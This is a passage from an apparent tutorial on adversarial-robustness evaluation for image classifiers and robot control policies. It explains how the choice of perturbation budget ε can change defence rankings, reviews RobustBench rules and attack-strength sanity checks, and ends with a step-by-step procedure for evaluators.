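| Accuracy at 8/255 | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| Median smallest harmful change | 0.030 (7.7/255) | 0.037 (9.4/255) |
| At ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) | Lower | Higher |
| At ε = 0.15 (about 38/255) | Higher | Lower |

Dong and colleagues plot the accuracies at 0.05 and 0.15 but don't give the numbers. PGD-AT is more accurate than TRADES when there is no attack, less accurate at small and moderate budgets, and more accurate again at large ones.

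The second change matters less than it may seem. A budget of 0.15 is almost five times what either defence was built to withstand, and many CIFAR-10 photographs are probably hard to recognise after changes that large. The attack also took only 20 steps at every budget, so PGD-AT may lead at 0.15 partly because the attack works less well on it. At 8/255, TRADES leads by 8.5 points under BIM and also leads under the other three white-box attacks in the study.

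An attack that looks for the smallest harmful change gives the whole curve in one run. PGD and BIM look for the most harmful change within a fixed ε, so Dong and colleagues repeated the attack at different budgets to find the smallest one that fooled the model on each image. Suppose BIM fools the model at 16/255 but not at 8/255. If it then succeeds at 12/255, fails at 10/255 and succeeds at 11/255, the image's measured limit is 11/255, after five runs. This assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one, which is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one.

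### How one ε can decide a ranking

The choice of ε matters more when the defences have different stated budgets. Suppose defence A trains at 4/255 and defence B at 8/255, and an evaluator measures these accuracies with the same strong attack:

| Test ε | Defence A (trained at 4/255) | Defence B (trained at 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 82% | 74% |
| 4/255 | 70% | 67% |
| 6/255 | 50% | 59% |
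| 8/255 | 30% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 10% | 30% |

Defence A beats defence B by three points at a budget of 4/255 but loses by twenty at 8/255. Their accuracy curves cross at about 4.5/255, so an evaluator can pick the winner by choosing a budget on one side of that point. Each developer could also publish a true result in which their own defence comes first.

MadryLab's ImageNet model trained at 4/255 is more accurate on clean images than its model trained at 8/255, but less accurate under attack at 8/255. Their accuracy curves must therefore cross at some attack budget between 0 and 8/255.

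### Three protocols and the questions they suit

An evaluator can test every defence at one common budget, test each at its own stated budget, or measure accuracy over a range of budgets. A common variant of the third protocol reports the median size of the smallest successful perturbation. For the two invented defences, the results are:

| Protocol | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common budget of 4/255 | Which defence gets more images right against an attacker with this limit? | A, 70% to 67% |
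| Common budget of 8/255 | The same question for a stronger attacker | B, 50% to 30% |
| Each stated budget | Is each developer's own claim true? | 70% for A at 4/255, 50% for B at 8/255 |
| Full curve | At which budgets is each defence better? | A below about 4.5/255, B above it |
| Median smallest perturbation | How large a change does it take to fool the model on half the images? | 6/255 for A, 8/255 for B |

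A common budget gives a proper ranking because every defence faces the same attacker, but the ranking's value depends on the reason for choosing that budget. The study by Dong and colleagues includes a defence called Convex, whose developers stated a budget of 2/255. At four times that budget, 8/255, Convex had 34.3% accuracy under BIM, 14 percentage points below PGD-AT. That comparison is fair for someone who expects attacks of 8/255, but it doesn't test the robustness that Convex's developers claimed at 2/255.

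To test a robustness claim, an evaluator has to use the budget stated in the claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this a rule for anyone who says they have broken a defence. If a defence's developers claim robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker who makes changes that are small in l∞ but larger than 1.5 in l2 may learn something useful about the defence, but hasn't disproved the claim.

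Scores measured at each defence's own stated budget shouldn't be ranked together, though. Defence A scores 70% and defence B 50%, but B is more accurate than A at 8/255 and nearly as accurate at 4/255. Developers could also move a defence up the ranking by lowering its stated budget. Lowering defence A's to 2/255 would raise its score to 82% with no change to the model.

Comparing full curves avoids both problems but doesn't always show which defence is better. If the curves cross, someone still has to decide which budgets matter. Averaging accuracy over each curve doesn't avoid this decision, because the average depends on the largest budget the evaluator includes. In the example, A has the higher average over 0, 2/255 and 4/255, but B has the higher average over all six budgets.

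The median also depends on a choice, though a less obvious one, since it is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50% and not some other level. It therefore comes from the same curve as accuracy at a fixed ε. PGD-AT's median of 0.030 is just below 8/255 (0.031), which fits its accuracy of 48.3% at that budget. The median does not measure how robust a defence is on the images that are easiest or hardest to attack. A defence that withstands 9/255 on 51% of images and nothing on the rest has a higher median than one that withstands 8/255 on all of them.

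Researchers can also make a comparison harder to read by reporting attack success instead of robust accuracy. Attack success is usually the share of initially correct answers that the attack changes to wrong ones. Convex's accuracy falls from 66.3% on clean images to 34.3% under attack, so its attack success rate is about 48%, compared with about 45% for PGD-AT. The two defences look almost equal by this measure, although PGD-AT classifies many more of the attacked images correctly. Reporting clean accuracy beside the success rate lets readers work out robust accuracy.

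### RobustBench's budgets and rules

RobustBench compares defences at common budgets, ranking CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in l∞ and, in a separate table, at 0.5 in l2. Its l∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It runs the same version of AutoAttack on every model, without tuning it to the individual defence.

This works only if AutoAttack suits the model, so RobustBench sets three conditions for entries. The model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, it must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation loop each time it classifies an image. AutoAttack can fail against a model that breaks these conditions even if the model isn't robust. The ensemble defence of Fort and Lakshminarayanan is randomised, so it doesn't meet the second condition, and its AutoAttack scores aren't directly comparable with those on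 the leaderboard.

Even for an eligible model, the AutoAttack figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If researchers find a stronger attack within the budget, RobustBench can list their lower figure. Carlini and colleagues recommend that papers do the same. If a defence's developers reported 99% robust accuracy and a later valid attack reduced this to 80%, anyone comparing a new defence with it should use 80%.

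A fixed ε makes results from different years comparable, but it also encourages developers to train for exactly that ε. Two models' scores at 8/255 don't show which would be better at 4/255 or 12/255, so a developer who expects an attacker with a different budget needs a curve of accuracy against ε.

### Giving a reason for ε

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify any limit they place on the attacker. The usual justification for a small ε is that small changes shouldn't alter an image's correct label. This assumption needs checking for each dataset. The human studies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found that it fails for some images even at the usual budgets.

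The right limit also depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues distinguish three common purposes: protecting a system from an actual attacker, finding out how badly a system could fail in unusual conditions, and comparing machines with people. Someone protecting a malware detector may not need to limit the size of the change, because an attacker can add as much harmless code as the file format allows, as long as the program still does its harmful work. A researcher comparing a classifier with people needs a limit within which people still give the right answer.

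A good reason to include a budget of 8/255 in a comparison is that earlier papers used it, so readers can see how a new defence ranks among the old ones. But its use in those papers isn't evidence that real attackers have this limit or that it suits a new dataset.

### Checking that success rises with the budget

As with detectors, if an attack's success rate falls as ε grows, the attack has failed to find some adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues say that the success rate should strictly increase, but it can also stay flat without any error, for example when the attack already succeeds on every image.

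Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, report a clear failure of this kind. They limited the total l1 change to 20 on ImageNet, then added a second limit on how far any single colour value could move. Although the second limit can only take options away from the attacker, the success of l1-APGD against a vision transformer (a type of image classifier) rose from 63.50% without it to 78.75% with a limit of 32/255 per value.

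The uncapped attack therefore missed at least 15 percentage points of successes, or about 122 of the 800 images. Its total should include the capped attack's successes, because every capped perturbation is also within the uncapped attack's limit.

Running the attack more times narrows the gap. On another ImageNet model, one run of l1-APGD succeeded on 88.71% of images without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the figures were 92.43% and 94.43%, so the gap had halved. This suggests that the uncapped search was incomplete, although Shirian and colleagues did not do enough runs to see whether the gap would close.

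### Checking accuracy at high distortion

The third check is to raise the budget to a point where accuracy should be no better than guessing, as it must be at an l∞ budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues also give an l2 limit for MNIST, where at least half the images are less than 9 away from an image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can submit the other image instead, so no useful classifier can have a median l2 robustness above 9.

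Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the accuracy curve until it reaches zero. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy can be no higher than the level of guessing, and a good attack normally pushes it well below that. In tests by Dong and colleagues, multi-step attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 model to zero.

These results test the attack, and researchers shouldn't report them as robustness scores. If defence A's accuracy falls to 0% at an l∞ budget of 0.5 and defence B's stays at 6%, the attack on B probably needs work, and the 6% doesn't make B more robust than A. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 at this budget, higher than either defence.

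Carlini and colleagues warn that the checks on their list are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. They chose each check because it would have exposed a flaw in a published test, so the list is most useful for finding mistakes.

### Equal ε but unequal attacks

Attacks with the same ε can still differ greatly in strength. ADP, another of the eight CIFAR-10 models, combines three networks trained to make varied predictions. The one-step attack FGSM at 8/255 was too weak to show that ADP was less robust than PGD-AT, and both had 56.0% accuracy. Under BIM, with 20 steps at the same budget, ADP's accuracy fell to 12.2% and PGD-AT's to 48.3%.

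Another defence, RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions. Its accuracy under NES, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model, was 79.7%, the highest of the eight defences. BIM, with access to averaged gradients, reduced its accuracy to 23.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute the high score under NES to random predictions that made the estimated gradients useless.

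Some defences, such as randomised ones, take more computation to attack properly, so giving every defence the same number of attack steps doesn't make the comparison fair. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. If it does, the attack needs more steps. They also argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence shouldn't get credit for surviving only the shorter attack. An evaluator can therefore treat two defences equally by tuning both attacks until they stop improving, even if one ends up with ten times as many steps.

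Compute can be part of the threat model when something outside the attacker's control limits it, such as a cap on queries. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that a defence meant to stop outsiders from training a language model on another model's answers could look effective or ineffective depending on how many queries they assumed an attacker could make.

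### An attack that stopped too early

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) shows how much a defence's score can depend on one attack setting. The study tests programs that control a simulated robot arm from camera images. The two tasks are moving a can into a bin and placing a square nut on a peg. The attacker uses gradients to find a pattern that makes the robot fail, then adds a patch with that pattern to the scene.

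Jiang first repeated the published attack with its stated step size of 0.0001, then raised the step size without changing how far the attack could alter the images. On the can task, a step size five times larger cut the robot's success rate from 18.5% to 3.0%. A further tenfold increase lowered it only to 2.5%, so the published step size was about a fifth of the size at which the attack stopped improving.

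The defence in this test fine-tunes the part of the network that processes images, so that the published patch changes its output less. The table gives success rates over 200 attempts. Without an attack, the undefended robot succeeded 98.5% of the time with the can and 94.0% with the nut.

| Task and step size | No defence | With defence | Gain in points | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
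| Can, published | 18.5% | 54.0% | 35.5 | 44.4% |
| Can, 5 times larger | 3.0% | 12.5% | 9.5 | 9.9% |
| Can, 50 times larger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7.0 | 7.3% |
| Nut, published | 70.0% | 80.5% | 10.5 | 43.8% |
| Nut, 50 times larger | 47.5% | 59.5% | 12.0 | 25.8% |

The defence undoes almost half of the damage in the first row, but only about a fourteenth against the strongest version of the same attack, so the first row alone could mislead a reader. The remaining gains are small but statistically significant on both tasks. Jiang also found that the defence hadn't masked the gradients. It made them much smaller, but an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient still takes a full-sized step.

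The last column divides the defence's gain by the damage the attack did:

share recovered = (defended − undefended) / (clean − undefended)

All three terms are success rates. Jiang uses this share because a stronger attack leaves more damage for a defence to undo, which can make the plain gain misleading. In the nut task, the stronger attack raises the damage from 24 to 46.5 points, while the defence's gain rises only from 10.5 to 12.0 points. The share of the damage that the defence undoes therefore falls from 43.8% to 25.8%, even though the defence appears to improve when judged by the plain gain.

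The share of the loss that a defence recovers is unreliable when the loss is small. If an attack lowers success by only two points, a random difference of one point changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share also doesn't show whether the defended system is usable, since recovering 50% of the loss could leave a success rate of 50% or 95%. It is best to report the share alongside the success rates.

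### When more steps stop helping

Jiang calibrated a second attack, which runs PGD on some of the camera images with an l∞ budget of 0.03. The robot with no added defence succeeded on 78% of attempts when the attack ran for 50 steps, 56% at 200 steps and 64% at 500. Jiang concluded that the attack levelled off by 200 steps and used that number for the main tests. The rise from 56% to 64% is probably noise, because repeating one test of 50 attempts also shifted its result by eight points.

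This second attack tested a different kind of defence. The robot's program regularly predicts its next several actions, so each action is predicted more than once, seven or eight times in one typical setting. The usual method takes a weighted average of these predictions, so one badly wrong prediction can change the result a lot. Jiang's defence takes the median, which stays within the range of the unaffected predictions as long as the attacker has corrupted fewer than half.

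The median recovered 81.8% of the loss under 50 attack steps, 75.0% under 200 and 77.8% under 500, so its score barely depended on the attack's compute. The fine-tuned network recovered 9.1% under 50 steps and 13.4% under 200, and did slightly worse than no defence under 500, though none of its three results is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The ranking of the two defences still depends on the threat model, because the median's advantage applies only to attacks that corrupt some of the predictions but not all. A patch that stays in the scene shifts all the overlapping predictions in a similar way, so the median shifts with them. The released patch had a success rate of 19% against both the average and the median, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.5%.

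With a second type of control program, a 200-step attack reduced success to zero for both the average and the median. When Jiang lowered the attack to 20 steps, the median raised success from 1.0% to 59.5%. The median therefore helps against a weak attack, but the 59.5% doesn't measure robustness at the stated ε, because the 200-step attack reduced success to zero within the same ε. The 20-step result would be relevant to an attacker who has to compute each change while the robot is moving, and so might be limited to a few steps. Otherwise, a fully tuned attack with a smaller ε would better distinguish the two methods.

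All these results come from simulations in a single recent study. The study varied the patch attack's step size in detail only on the can task, so the exact factor of five may not apply elsewhere.

### How the reference point changes a conclusion

Shirian and colleagues wanted to know how much an l1 attack depends on making large changes to a few colour values. They used reference budgets of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. For each model, they looked for the tightest cap on the change to any single value that kept at least 95% of the attack's success without a cap.

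An attack budget of 4 affects CIFAR-10 models very differently. The uncapped l1-APGD attack succeeded on 96.04% of the images that an ordinary network had classified correctly, but on 8.65% of those that Croce and Hein's l1-trained network had classified correctly. Conclusions about the second network at this budget therefore rest on roughly 750 successful attacks out of 8,706. At the other reference budget, ε = 12, Croce and Hein's own test implies a success rate of about 30% for that network, which makes it look much more vulnerable.

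Shirian and colleagues tested ordinary CIFAR networks at budgets of 2 and 4, and added a larger budget of 12 for the l1-trained network. They wanted budgets at which the uncapped attack neither nearly always succeeded nor nearly always failed. Such budgets are useful for studying how an attack behaves on one model, but they can't be used to rank models, because each model faces a different attacker. The researchers don't combine the larger budgets across models.

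The result of the 95% test also depends on the baseline attack. On the vision transformer, l1-APGD succeeded 67.25% of the time with a cap of 4/255 per value and 63.50% of the time with no cap. The capped attack therefore kept 106% of the uncapped success rate, which passes the test. But with a looser cap, the same attack succeeded 78.75% of the time, using perturbations that were also valid for the uncapped attack. Measured against 78.75%, the tighter cap keeps only 85% of the success rate and fails.

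A weak baseline can make a restriction look harmless in another way. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, l1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap, while SLIDE kept all its successes with a cap of 4/255. Without a cap, SLIDE had succeeded on only 6.02% of images, compared with 20.79% for l1-APGD. SLIDE had probably succeeded only on the easiest images, where an attacker can fool the model without changing any value much.

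### A procedure for evaluators

The order matters, because an evaluator who sees the scores before choosing the budget can choose one that favours a particular defence.

1. Write down the threat model. It should include what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the defence, the norm, the pixel scale and any limit on queries. Without this, nobody can tell whether a successful attack disproves the developers' claim.

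2. Choose ε and give the reason for it. For a new dataset, show people a sample of images altered at that ε and ask them to name the class. This catches budgets at which the attack can change what the image shows, as in the MNIST tests at 0.4. Any rule for excluding invalid images should also be in place before the test, so that developers can't use it to remove their model's errors afterwards.

3. Choose the protocol. A ranking needs a common budget, a test of developers' claims needs each stated budget, and a curve that covers both will show whether the order changes between them. For defences trained at 4/255 and 8/255, testing at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12/255 would be enough to find most crossings. This prevents one convenient ε from deciding the winner.

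4. Fix the test images and the scoring. All defences should face the same images, preferably at least 1,000 of them, since a score near 50% from 100 images has a margin of error of about ten points. The evaluator also has to decide how to count rejected inputs and how often to run a randomised model, and should report clean accuracy in every case. Otherwise a detector that rejects everything, or a classifier that gets several guesses, can get a high score.

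5. Tune an attack for each defence on a separate set of images. Vary the step size, then double the steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising. Include at least one attack that doesn't use the defence's gradients, in case they are misleading. This step prevents the mistake in the published patch attack, which made a weak defence look several times better than it was.

6. Keep the limit inside the search and measure it from the original image. This prevents changes from accumulating, as they did in the first attack on the ensemble defence, and still lets the search begin with a larger radius. Waiting until the end to enforce a limit causes the opposite error. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished l1-APGD perturbations to 16/255 per value, the attack succeeded 46.72% of the time, compared with about 92% when it respected that limit throughout. For another attack, the figures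 were 3.83% and about 92%.

7. Combine the attacks image by image. An image counts as robust at ε only if every attack within ε fails on it, including attacks run at smaller budgets. If two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images but share only 20 of them, the model's measured robust accuracy is 40%, not 60%. Averaging the attacks, or reporting only the better one, would overstate it.

8. Check the curve. Look at each attack's results before combining them, because the combined success rate can't fall as ε grows and would hide a faulty run. If one attack does worse with a larger budget, or leaves accuracy above guessing at an l∞ budget of 0.5, return to the tuning step. These checks catch an attack that is failing for reasons unrelated to the defence's robustness.

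9. Verify the final inputs with a separate script, as the attackers of the ensemble defence now do. The script should also confirm that every pixel value is in the valid range. Publishing the saved inputs with the code lets other researchers repeat the check, which would have exposed the error in the ensemble test without anyone needing to rerun the attack.
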